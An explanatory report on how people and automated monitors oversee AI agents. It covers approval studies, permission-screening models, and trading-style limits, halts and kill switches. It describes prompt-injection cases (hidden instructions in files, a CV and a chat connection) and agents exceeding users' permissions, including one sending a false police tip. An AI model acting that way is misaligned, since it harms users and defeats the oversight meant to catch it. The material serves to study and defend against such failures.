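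People also have reasons not to report incidents. Segal points out that an employee who ran a malicious coding test during a job interview can report it only by admitting that they were looking for another job, perhaps on a company laptop. He has no information that this happened at Binance. He proposes that employers promise in advance not to punish anyone who reports such a mistake. A similar promise might encourage employees to admit that they had turned off an agent's approval prompts.

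Surveys can include incidents that companies never publish, but those by security vendors often combine confirmed incidents with suspected ones. A manager who suspects that an agent leaked data may be right, or may only have seen an unexplained log entry. A high percentage in such a survey therefore doesn't show what share of companies were harmed, and the vendor has an interest in the figure being high.

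## Whether human reviewers catch what they are shown

A reviewer can prevent harm only by recognising that something is wrong with an agent's action. In experiments published in 2026, reviewers missed between a quarter and nine-tenths of the harmful or faulty actions they saw, depending on the task and how much information they had. Usage data show that people approve nearly everything programming agents ask to do, but that alone can't prove that people are careless.

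### How often people approve

In its manual mode, Claude Code asks before it runs a command or changes a file. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of these requests. A quarter of interactive sessions start with the requests switched off, and 62% of users have at some point switched them off or told the program not to ask again about a command.

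Approving 97% of requests would be correct if 97% were harmless, and most requests probably are. Anthropic suspects that users approve out of habit, because they reject 39% of the plans the agent proposes, but a plan gives people more to disagree with. Experienced users use automatic approval more, but this evidence is ambiguous too. They also interrupt more often, and Anthropic points out that manual approval was the default, so some may have been changing a setting they never wanted.

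Independent data also show approval rising with experience. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people through 11,429 reviews of agents' code changes in open-source projects. Between the first and last tenth of each person's reviews, the approval rate rose from 27.9% to 42.4% and the number of comments per review fell by 22%. Approval of changes written by humans fell in the same projects, so the reviewers were not becoming more lenient in general. But the study did not measure code quality, and approval may have risen partly because the agents' code improved.

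In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 programmers who use agents. Of these, 64% said they often approved at least one type of action, such as internet access or a destructive command, without looking closely. Programmers who read the agent's code carefully were almost as likely to do this as the others (61% against 67%). Those who had heard of security or privacy problems with agents were more likely to do it than those who hadn't (70% against 43%), and the difference remained after adjusting for how much they used agents.

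### Experiments with dangerous requests

Anthropic hired 1,053 paid testers for a programming study and replaced one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not for what. Only 143, or 13.6%, refused the command. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. This loss of attention after many similar messages is called *alert fatigue*, and it may also be why Knight Capital's staff left warning e-mails unread.

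The testers were not working on their own projects and had nothing to lose, so they may have been less careful than ordinary users. Anthropic also sells the automatic alternative it compared them with. Smaller academic experiments found error rates that were lower but still high.

Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, tested how well people judge agents' requests that look harmless out of context. In their main example, a user tells an agent to send an auditor only the totals from some invoices. A hidden instruction leads the agent to copy the full invoice data into a report, and the agent then asks to send the report to the auditor. The recipient is correct and the file name is unremarkable, so a reviewer has to know what went into the file to spot the problem. Eighty volunteers each judged 12 requests, half of them unsafe, using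 one of four displays.

| What the reviewer saw | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description of the action | 55% | 92% | 16 seconds |
| Exact details of the action | 43% | 90% | 23 seconds |
| Details, the user's instructions and a log of earlier steps | 33% | 88% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, arranged to show the consequence | 24% | 86% | 33 seconds |

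More evidence clearly helped, but it doubled the time per decision. The difference between the last two displays could be due to chance. Half of the requests were unsafe, which probably kept the volunteers more alert than a reviewer who sees one unsafe request in a thousand.

Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, asked people from outside the software industry to supervise an assistant through a simulated day. Seven of its 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for. Participants who decided on every action approved 40% of those seven, and spent about 8 seconds on each request. Most let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight, which was hardly a mistake, and the approval rate falls to 32% without that action. But about a third let it read their private messages.

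### Errors in work that looks finished

*Automation bias* is the tendency to accept what an automated system produces without looking for evidence against it. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 programmers an agent whose code sometimes contained a defect that the supplied checks did not detect. The programmers fixed the defect in 28 of 71 tasks. In 34 of the other 43, they rated their confidence in the code at 4 or 5 out of 5.

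Seeing the agent fail made reviewers more careful, but apparently not for long. They fixed the hidden defect in 12 of 24 cases when it came directly after a task in which the checks had visibly failed, but in 1 of 11 when one task with correct code came in between.

People do even worse when they have no reason to expect a problem. In *Are You Sure?*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) had 303 people do ordinary work with agents that the researchers had secretly compromised. In one task, a hidden note in a job applicant's CV changed how the agent ranked the candidates. With only a general disclaimer at the start, 8.6% noticed anything unusual. A constant reminder raised this to 20%, and an alert that interrupted their work raised it to 25%.

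A clearer display can also give false reassurance. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports a study of 12 people in which a redesigned summary of the agent's work helped participants find errors faster but did not meaningfully improve their accuracy. When participants using the new summary missed an error, they were more confident than people using the old display.

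None of these experiments tested how well people judge a breaking news story under time pressure, which would probably be harder than spotting a dangerous command.

### One reviewer and 200 requests an hour

Suppose a firm's agents make 200 requests an hour and each request takes 30 seconds to check. A reviewer who never takes a break can check 120 an hour, so 80 pile up every hour. After an eight-hour day, 640 requests are waiting, which is more than five hours of work.

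The reviewer can keep up by either skimming everything or checking a random sample and letting the rest through. The medians and error rates from Hossain and colleagues' first and last displays give a rough idea of how each would work.

| Method | Requests checked per hour | Unsafe requests caught among those checked | Share of all unsafe requests caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skim every request in 16 seconds | 200 | 45% | 45% |
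| Check a sample with full evidence in 33 seconds | 108 | 76% | 41% |

Both methods miss more than half of the unsafe requests, and the reviewer would catch fewer as fatigue set in over a working day. With a second reviewer, the firm could check every request with full evidence, but about a quarter of the unsafe ones would still get through. To do much better, the firm has to send the reviewer fewer requests and choose them well.

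### Asking only about large or irreversible actions

If only 0.8% of actions are irreversible, as in Anthropic's usage data, the reviewer would see fewer than two of the 200 requests each hour and could spend many minutes on each. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make permission decisions, suggests that requests should also show whether the action can be undone.

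It is hard to recognise which actions matter. Sending the auditor a report looks routine, and twenty payments of $50 would each pass under a $100 threshold. Hossain and colleagues built software that records which data went into each file, and it detected 89% of violations in their tests. When it blocked actions automatically, the share of runs in which one agent did something harmful fell from 43% to 5%.

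A *sandbox*, a sealed-off environment where an agent can work without asking permission, also reduces the number of requests. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) cites Anthropic's figure that sandboxing cut Claude Code's permission requests by 84%. A sandbox protects the owner only if someone has configured it correctly, and it can't contain an e-mail or a share purchase, which must leave it to take effect.

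Letting users set rules in advance worked less well in Yan's experiment. Participants could choose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action, such as spending money or deleting something. They chose "ask" 81% of the time, which only postponed the decision, and then approved 67% of the excessive actions they were asked about.

### Letting a second model screen the requests

Since August 2026, new Claude Code sessions on most individual and team plans have used a second model to approve or block actions. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that this model receives the user's messages and the proposed action, but not the agent's explanations, which might sway its decision, or outside content, which might contain hidden instructions. A quick first check flags anything suspicious, and a slower second check decides whether to block it.

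In Anthropic's tests, the system blocked 0.4% of harmless actions, which would be less than one an hour at 200 requests an hour. It missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone too far, though with so few cases the true rate could be from about 10% to 30%. It also blocked 89% of the dangerous commands shown to paid testers, more than six times as many as the testers blocked.

Anthropic also reports that none of 720 hidden-instruction attacks succeeded with the second model on. But only 0.09% succeeded against its latest models with the second model off, so there were almost no successful attacks for it to stop. Willison (2026), who named the "lethal trifecta", wants more independent confirmation.

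An independent test on less obvious cases gave much worse results. *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) used tasks from *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) that leave it unclear how far the user's permission extends. In one task, the user asks an agent to delete old files without saying whose, and the agent includes a colleague's. The second model approved 54% of the actions that exceeded the user's permission in Claude Code, 80% in Qwen Code and 93% in OpenAI's Codex.

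The main cause was missing information. For 132 of the 143 excessive actions, the limit that the agent broke appeared neither in the request nor in anything the agent had read. When the researchers added a sentence stating the limits, the approval rate for these actions fell to between 8% and 26%. With that sentence added, the agents also proposed no excessive actions in 384 repeated tasks. But the researchers took the limits from the answer key, and an ordinary user may not think of the right limit until something goes wrong.

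A user reviewing an agent's commands has the advantage of knowing whose files she meant. Anthropic's comparison with paid testers could not measure this advantage, because the commands were dangerous whatever the user wanted.

Having a model screen actions before a person reviews them does not automatically produce better decisions. In another part of Yan's experiment, a model approved eight routine actions and passed the other ten, including all seven excessive ones, to a person. The participants had fewer decisions to make, but they approved 46% of the excessive actions, no better than the 40% among people who had to decide on every action.

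### Checking afterwards, with the power to undo

Claude Code lets an agent edit files inside a project without asking, because programmers can review the changes later and restore an earlier version. The agent doesn't have to wait, and the reviewer can look at the finished work as a whole.

Later review works only if someone does it, and just 20% of the programmers in Wu and colleagues' survey logged or audited their agents' actions. Dhanorkar (2026) found in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* that some developers treat passing tests as a guarantee that code is correct, but the hidden defects in Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment also passed the tests. Later review also can't undo a password leak or a completed trade, so it is best suited to work that its owner can still restore.

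### What Article 14 requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires companies to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, remain aware of automation bias, notice malfunctions, disregard or reverse the system's output, and stop it. The article does not generally require a person to approve each action, but for remote biometric identification, such as face recognition in a crowd, two people must normally confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

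The article applies only to uses that the Act classes as high-risk, such as hiring and assessing people's creditworthiness. An agent that writes code or trades its owner's shares is not high-risk for that reason alone. The obligations were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but EU lawmakers have agreed to postpone them to 2 December 2027 for most high-risk uses, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices.

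Article 14 sets no minimum for how many errors the overseers must catch. A company could give its reviewers training, clear information and a stop button, and they might still approve most of the dangerous requests they see.

### Should a person approve every consequential action?

Supporters of human approval can argue that the owner knows what she wanted, bears the loss and may notice a mistake that the agent and a similar model both make. Even Anthropic, which promotes automatic screening, advises users to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 65% of programmers wanted agents to check with them before changing critical or security-sensitive code.

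The opposing view is that agents work too fast and produce too much for people to do this. In the same survey, 69% agreed that reading code line by line could not keep up with what agents produce. A rushed approval may be worse than none if it leads a firm to drop other safeguards or to blame whoever gave the approval.

Whether human approval is practical depends largely on how many of an agent's actions count as consequential. If an office agent does something irreversible twice an hour, a person can review each of those actions carefully, and the experiments suggest giving the reviewer full evidence and few other interruptions. A trading agent may place hundreds of orders an hour, too many for its owner to check properly, but she can set trading limits and decide whether to approve the rare order that exceeds them.

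## How far the lessons of trading carry over to agents

If automatic limits can contain a trading program that nobody can watch closely enough, similar limits might contain an agent that sends e-mails, changes code or makes payments. Written out in full, the argument is:

1. Agents, like trading programs, act faster than people can check.
2. Automatic stops and limits reduced the harm that trading programs did in markets.
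3. The conditions that made those stops and limits work also hold for agents.
4. Automatic stops and limits would therefore reduce the harm that agents do.

The claim about speed is mostly true. The CFA Institute, an association of investment professionals, says that most governance frameworks assume clear approval points, whereas agents make thousands of small decisions at machine speed. A single language-model agent is slow by trading standards and may take minutes to make one decision, but a company can run hundreds at once. Checks can also come late for reasons other than speed. In January 2025, the investment firm Two Sigma settled SEC charges for $90 million after a researcher changed its live trading models for nearly four years without adequate oversight.

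The evidence from trading is stronger for some safeguards than for others. An internal cap on orders would have stopped most of the damage at Knight Capital and Citigroup, but economists still disagree about whether market-wide halts calm prices.

Whether the conditions carry over depends on what the agent does. An agent that trades American shares operates under them, because its orders go through the same brokers and exchanges as everyone else's. The American share-trading halts do not cover agents that trade cryptocurrency. OECD's *Gemini Launches AI-Driven Agentic Trading on Crypto Exchange* (2026) reports that Gemini, a cryptocurrency exchange, lets customers connect ChatGPT and Claude to their accounts. Agents that send e-mail, change code or make payments usually operate under only some of the conditions.

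### A number that shows when something is wrong

A share price is a convenient trigger for a circuit breaker because everyone can see it, it changes within seconds and it combines the effects of all the trading. E-mail has no comparable measure. A company can count the messages its agents send, and a jump from 50 an hour to 5,000 would be a good reason to stop them. But a count would miss a single message with the company's payroll attached, which can do more harm than a thousand meeting reminders.

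Code is easier to measure once it is running, because crashes and failed requests show up within minutes. Payments are most like market trades, since they are already measured in numbers and a bank can cap the total. However, the amount may not distinguish a payment to a thief from a payment to a supplier.

*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a framework written for Australia's AI Safety Institute, suggests limiting how often each agent acts and uses its tools, as well as its total use of resources. It acknowledges that setting the thresholds is difficult. American exchanges had decades of price data and still had to change their thresholds several times.

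*Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper, proposes watching for sudden growth in transactions between agents, or for one group of agents taking an unusual share of resources. Unusual activity is not always harmful, so these signs could set off an alarm on the first day of a sale as well as during an attack.

### A gate that every action passes through

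A broker can reject a bad order because the order has no other way to reach the exchange. A company can set up similar checkpoints for an agent's actions, using the mail server for e-mail, the code review system for software and the bank for payments.

Agents, however, often have other routes to the same result. An agent that can't use the mail server may still be able to send text through a web form, as Claude Haiku 4.5 did when it submitted a false tip to the Philadelphia police. An agent with a password for the live database can change it without going through code review. Payments usually have to pass through a bank or card network, but the thieves at Binance moved cryptocurrency outside the normal withdrawal system.

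New routes can also appear after the company has built its gate. Reid and colleagues describe a demonstration by the security company Zenity Labs, in which a hidden instruction made an OpenClaw agent set up a new chat connection. The agent then accepted messages from an account the attacker controlled. The recommended defence is to list the services an agent may contact and block everything else.

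Such a list supplies the missing gate, but it also removes much of what makes a general-purpose agent useful. Similarly, Tomašev and colleagues write that agents are valuable because they can affect the outside world, but that every channel through which they do so can also cause harm.

### Actions that someone can cancel

Trading firms can cancel orders that have not yet been filled, but exchanges rarely undo completed trades, and Knight had to keep most of its mistaken ones. The lesson for agents is therefore mainly about cancelling actions before they take effect.

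Partnership on AI's *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents*, written partly by staff of OpenAI and Microsoft, classes financial transactions, deletions and sent messages as irreversible. This is a sensible default, although a deletion does little harm if there is a recent backup, and British banks can hold suspicious payments for days. Code is easy to restore because programmers normally keep every earlier version, but earlier versions don't help if data has leaked.

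Cancelling an action is harder when it involves another organisation. Reid and colleagues point out that the first organisation can't reverse the action alone and has to rely on cooperation, contracts or the courts, all of which are slow.

In one example, a company authorises a purchasing agent to spend $20,000, realises it meant $10,000 and lowers the limit. The agent checked its authority only at the start of the negotiation, so it agrees to a price above the new limit. Checking again just before the purchase would have prevented this. The marketplace could also give buyers a cooling-off period before a deal becomes final.

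### Knowing whose agent it is

British trading firms must be able to trace every order to its source. Agents often send e-mail from their owner's address and save code under their owner's name, so the records may not show whether a person or an agent acted. Payment systems have made more progress in identifying agents. Mastercard's Agent Pay, which started in Australia in January 2026, lets the merchant and the banks see that an agent made the purchase.

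Enforcing limits on agents requires knowing who owns them, because one owner can run many agents. If a marketplace lets each agent spend $500 a day without approval, an owner with 100 agents can spend $50,000 a day. The marketplace therefore needs a limit per owner, which it can enforce only if it knows which agents have the same owner. On Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, security researchers identified only about 17,000 people behind more than 1.5 million agents, an average of nearly 90 agents each.

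Tomašev and colleagues propose that every agent have a cryptographic identifier tied to its owner's verified legal identity before it may enter a marketplace. Marketplaces can enforce this rule, but no one can do so across the open internet. According to Reid and colleagues, the technical standards are mature, but no widely trusted organisation issues such identifiers, and people who run their own agents don't have to get one. A possible model is Let's Encrypt, a free service that helped make encrypted connections nearly universal on the web, but no one has yet agreed to run or fund an equivalent for agents.

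### Someone with the power to halt

A company can halt its own agents, but this takes more preparation than installing an off switch. Stanford Law School's *Kill Switches Don’t Work If the Agent Writes the Policy* warns that stopping an agent does not stop other agents it has already given work to. Reid and colleagues recommend passing the shutdown signal on to these sub-agents and giving each one a time limit, so that any sub-agent the signal misses will stop when its time runs out.

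If a failure spreads through services that many companies share, no one has the power to halt it across those companies. Operators have no forum for acting together, and it is unclear what legal protection they would have if they interrupted other people's business.

The developer of a popular model could stop serving it, which would halt the agents that depend on it. But some owners would switch their agents to another model, and the developer can't shut down copies of an open-weight model on other people's computers. The halt would also be much more disruptive than a pause in share trading, because investors can usually wait 15 minutes, while a hospital might be using the same model to answer calls.

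Trading provides a good argument for limits inside one company but a weak one for stopping many companies' agents at once. A cap inside one company requires only something to count and a checkpoint that the company controls, so it transfers well to payments and reasonably well to code. For e-mail, it can limit how many messages go out but not what they contain. A halt across many companies also needs a shared warning sign, known participants and someone with authority to act, and most of these are missing outside financial markets.

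### Proposals for stopping or slowing many agents

In *Agents of change*, a Bank of England speech of 30 June, Breeden (2026) asked whether markets need something like circuit breakers or kill switches to limit or stop trading if faulty AI models cause a meltdown, but did not recommend a particular rule. The Bank of England, Germany's central bank and the Bank for International Settlements are experimenting with simulations to find out which features of agents lead to herding. Breeden suggested that such work could also examine possible circuit breakers or kill switches.

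This idea has a better chance than most because financial markets already meet the conditions. But to stop only the faulty models, an exchange would have to know which model was behind each order. Without that information, it could only halt trading for everyone, as ordinary circuit breakers do.

Breeden also said that relying on a human in the loop for every agent action is "unlikely to be realistic". For payments, she left open how a customer should authorise a series of purchases and who should bear the loss when one is mistaken or fraudulent.

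Tomašev and colleagues propose circuit breakers with several levels. The lowest would slow particular agents or charge them more for each transaction, and the highest would pause all non-essential agent activity until someone had analysed the problem. They assume that agents trade in a specially built marketplace, with registered owners and controlled connections to the outside world. The ability to halt agents would therefore depend on building this marketplace, and nobody has shown that it would attract enough users to matter.

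Reid and colleagues include mandatory transaction delays among the controls they describe, though they make no policy recommendations. In their example, many customers in a market such as insurance have agents that look for the cheapest policy. One insurer cuts its price slightly, and thousands of agents switch to it. The insurer then raises its price because of the surge, and the agents all move to the next insurer. A delay between an agent's decision and the switch would give insurers and regulators time to respond.

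Giving every agent the same delay might not help, however. The agents would still switch together, and acting on older prices could make the swings larger. Delays of different lengths would spread the switches out, much as varied decision times reduced crashes in Wang and Saxena's simulated market.

The idea of slowing orders is older than language-model agents. *Selling Spirals* (Frazier, 2024) describes a proposal by Albert Kyle, who helped analyse the 2010 flash crash. Traders would state the maximum speed at which they wanted to buy, and the exchange would fill the order gradually. Frazier also reports that the economist Tyler Cowen, responding to fears that many firms would rely on the same model, expected the number and variety of models to grow, which would make a crash less likely. Later evidence that models from different companies often make the same mistakes weakens Cowen's argument,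 so limiting the speed of orders looks like the safer choice.

The Partnership on AI focuses on individual agents. It recommends automatic monitoring that tracks an agent's behaviour in real time and either halts the agent or calls in a person. The monitoring should be stricter when more is at stake, when actions are harder to reverse and when the agent has more freedom to choose its tools. A developer could start immediately, because this needs no authority over other companies. But if the monitor detects a problem only after the agent has acted, it may be too late.

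### When detection comes too late

In *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, Nagaraj and Lee (2026) present a mathematical result on this problem. They argue that the only way to contain irreversible harm is to prevent the action, rather than detect and reverse the mistake. Both work at the Federal Reserve but wrote the paper in a personal capacity.

Their first version of the result uses *expected shortfall*, which here means the average loss in the worst 1% of cases. Suppose an agent causes an irreversible accident in a share *p* of its tasks, and each accident costs at least *θ*. If *p* is below 1%, all the accidents fit into the worst 1% of cases, so

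average loss in the worst 1% ≥ θ × p ÷ 0.01

In Nagaraj and Lee's illustration, *θ* is $50,000 and *p* is about 0.59%, which gives at least $29,500. The owner will accept at most $2,500. Better review and backups reduce other losses, but by assumption they don't affect these accidents. The owner can therefore meet the limit only with a preventive control, such as removing the agent's permission to perform the action.

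A second version covers monitoring over time. If irreversible accidents happen at an average rate of *Λ* per year, the chance of at least one in *T* years is

1 − e^(−ΛT)

At a rate of 0.1 per year, the chance is 9.5% in the first year. The formula has no term for monitoring, so the number of monitors does not affect the chance it gives.

Both versions assume that nobody can intercept the harmful action. In the version with monitoring, the action is instantaneous and monitoring does not affect how often it happens. The conclusion follows almost immediately from these assumptions. Nagaraj and Lee say that the claim depends on how a system's controls are arranged and is not a universal law. Their figures are illustrative.

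If a reviewer blocks some share of the irreversible actions, the minimum loss falls by the same share. In Hossain and colleagues' experiment, reviewers with the best display stopped 76% of unsafe requests. At that rate, the minimum loss falls from $29,500 to about $7,100, which is still nearly three times the $2,500 the owner will accept. To reach that limit through review alone, the reviewer would have to stop about 92%.

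The assumption also fails if the action takes time to become final. Detection can then work, provided that

time until the action is final > time to detect the problem + time to stop the action

A monitor that needs 4 minutes to detect a problem and 3 to cancel a transfer can prevent the loss if the transfer becomes final after 10 minutes, but not if the transfer is instant. Nagaraj and Lee accept this and count settlement delays and confirmation steps as prevention, because they change what the agent can do. The result therefore shows that monitoring can prevent harm from an irreversible action only if the designer has built in a delay before the action takes effect.

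Even with a delay, adding more monitors helps only if they make different mistakes. Nagaraj and Lee show that shared errors limit a group of monitors just as they limit an average over similar trading models. If the errors of any two monitors have a correlation of 0.5, averaging five monitors reduces the error variance to 60% of a single monitor's, and averaging a hundred reduces it only to 50.5%. Five programs that all read the same activity log may therefore be little better than one, and a forged entry in the log could mislead them all.

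### Objections to automatic stops

A halt can leave a job half-done. Suppose an agent is moving a clinic's appointments to a new calendar and deletes each one from the old calendar before copying it. If the agent is halted between the two steps, an appointment is lost. The agent can avoid this by copying before it deletes, and the halt can take effect after it finishes moving the current appointment.

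The blog post *sovereign infrastructure ai agents handling capital* points out that stopping a trading agent does not stop the orders it has already sent. It recommends blocking new actions first, then completing or cancelling those under way in a set order. Tomašev and colleagues would also require a safe way to resume if the halt was a false alarm.

These measures won't work for every job. For example, an agent might have bought shares but not yet bought protection against a fall in their price. Stopping it at that point leaves the owner exposed, but letting it continue may be dangerous if the agent is causing the problem. The halt has to trigger an alert that lists exactly what work remains unfinished, and someone has to be available to deal with that work.

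People may also trigger halts on purpose. If a shop's agent stops after 100 refund requests in an hour, a rival could send 100 false ones on the busiest day of the year. Reid and colleagues propose hiding the conditions that trigger a halt on shared resources, and Tomašev and colleagues would keep details of the monitoring from the agents. Secrecy makes an attack harder, but it also prevents honest users from planning around the threshold, and a patient attacker can still find it by trial and error.

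Narrower halts seem a better answer. The shop could pause refunds above a set amount and continue to take orders, which would leave the rival much less to gain. Tomašev and colleagues also suggest that agents pay a deposit before taking on high-stakes tasks and lose it if they behave maliciously or negligently. That would make deliberate disruption expensive, though only where the marketplace can identify who caused it.

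Careful users may object to paying for other people's mistakes. The Partnership on AI acknowledges that monitoring can cost about as much as running the agent, and that a badly adjusted monitor can overwhelm people with alarms. Tomašev and colleagues add that safety checks can make an agent slower and more expensive, so customers may choose a competitor with fewer checks.

Much of this burden comes from applying the same control to every action. If an agent takes 50 steps to prepare and send a payment, a ten-minute hold on each step adds more than eight hours, while a hold on only the payment adds ten minutes. Competition is harder to deal with. Tomašev and colleagues hope that customers will pay more for certified agents, but a requirement that applies to everyone would be more reliable. Brokers can't attract customers by skipping checks on their orders, because the Market Access Rule requires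 all brokers to carry out those checks.

### Market safeguards and their agent counterparts

These ratings are judgements about how well each safeguard would reduce harm from agents. They are based on the market record, tests and incidents involving agents or software, and whether the conditions each safeguard needs to work are met.

| Market safeguard | Agent counterpart | Strength of the evidence |
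|---|---|---|
| Limit on an order before it leaves the firm | Cap on payments, deletions or messages, enforced outside the model | Fairly strong. The arithmetic is clear for Knight and Citigroup, and caps helped in simulations. They can't judge what a message says. |
| Throttle on repeated orders | Limit on how often an agent can repeat an action | Moderate. It suits runaway loops like Knight's but can't stop a single disastrous command. |
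| Kill function | Switch that stops an agent and its sub-agents and cancels their permissions | Moderate. Knight and Binance show the cost of not having one ready, but it can't undo completed actions. |
| Forced delay | Hold before an irreversible action, with a check during the wait | Moderate. Waiting would have kept out most known malicious software packages, but there is little evidence for e-mail. Microsecond delays are irrelevant. |
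| Cancellation of mistaken trades | Backups, earlier versions and cooling-off periods | Strong for files and code with good backups, weak for messages and completed payments. |
| Price band on one share | Pause for one agent or service when its activity is abnormal | Weak. In simulations, price bands missed a crash that happened gradually, and most agent activity has no equivalent of a price. |
| Market-wide circuit breaker | Pause for many companies' agents at once | Weak. The market evidence is disputed, a halt worked in a simulation that favoured it, and outside finance nobody has the authority to order one. |
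| Record of who sent each order | Identifier that links each agent to its owner | Weak as prevention, because nobody has tested it. It would make investigations and limits per owner much easier. |
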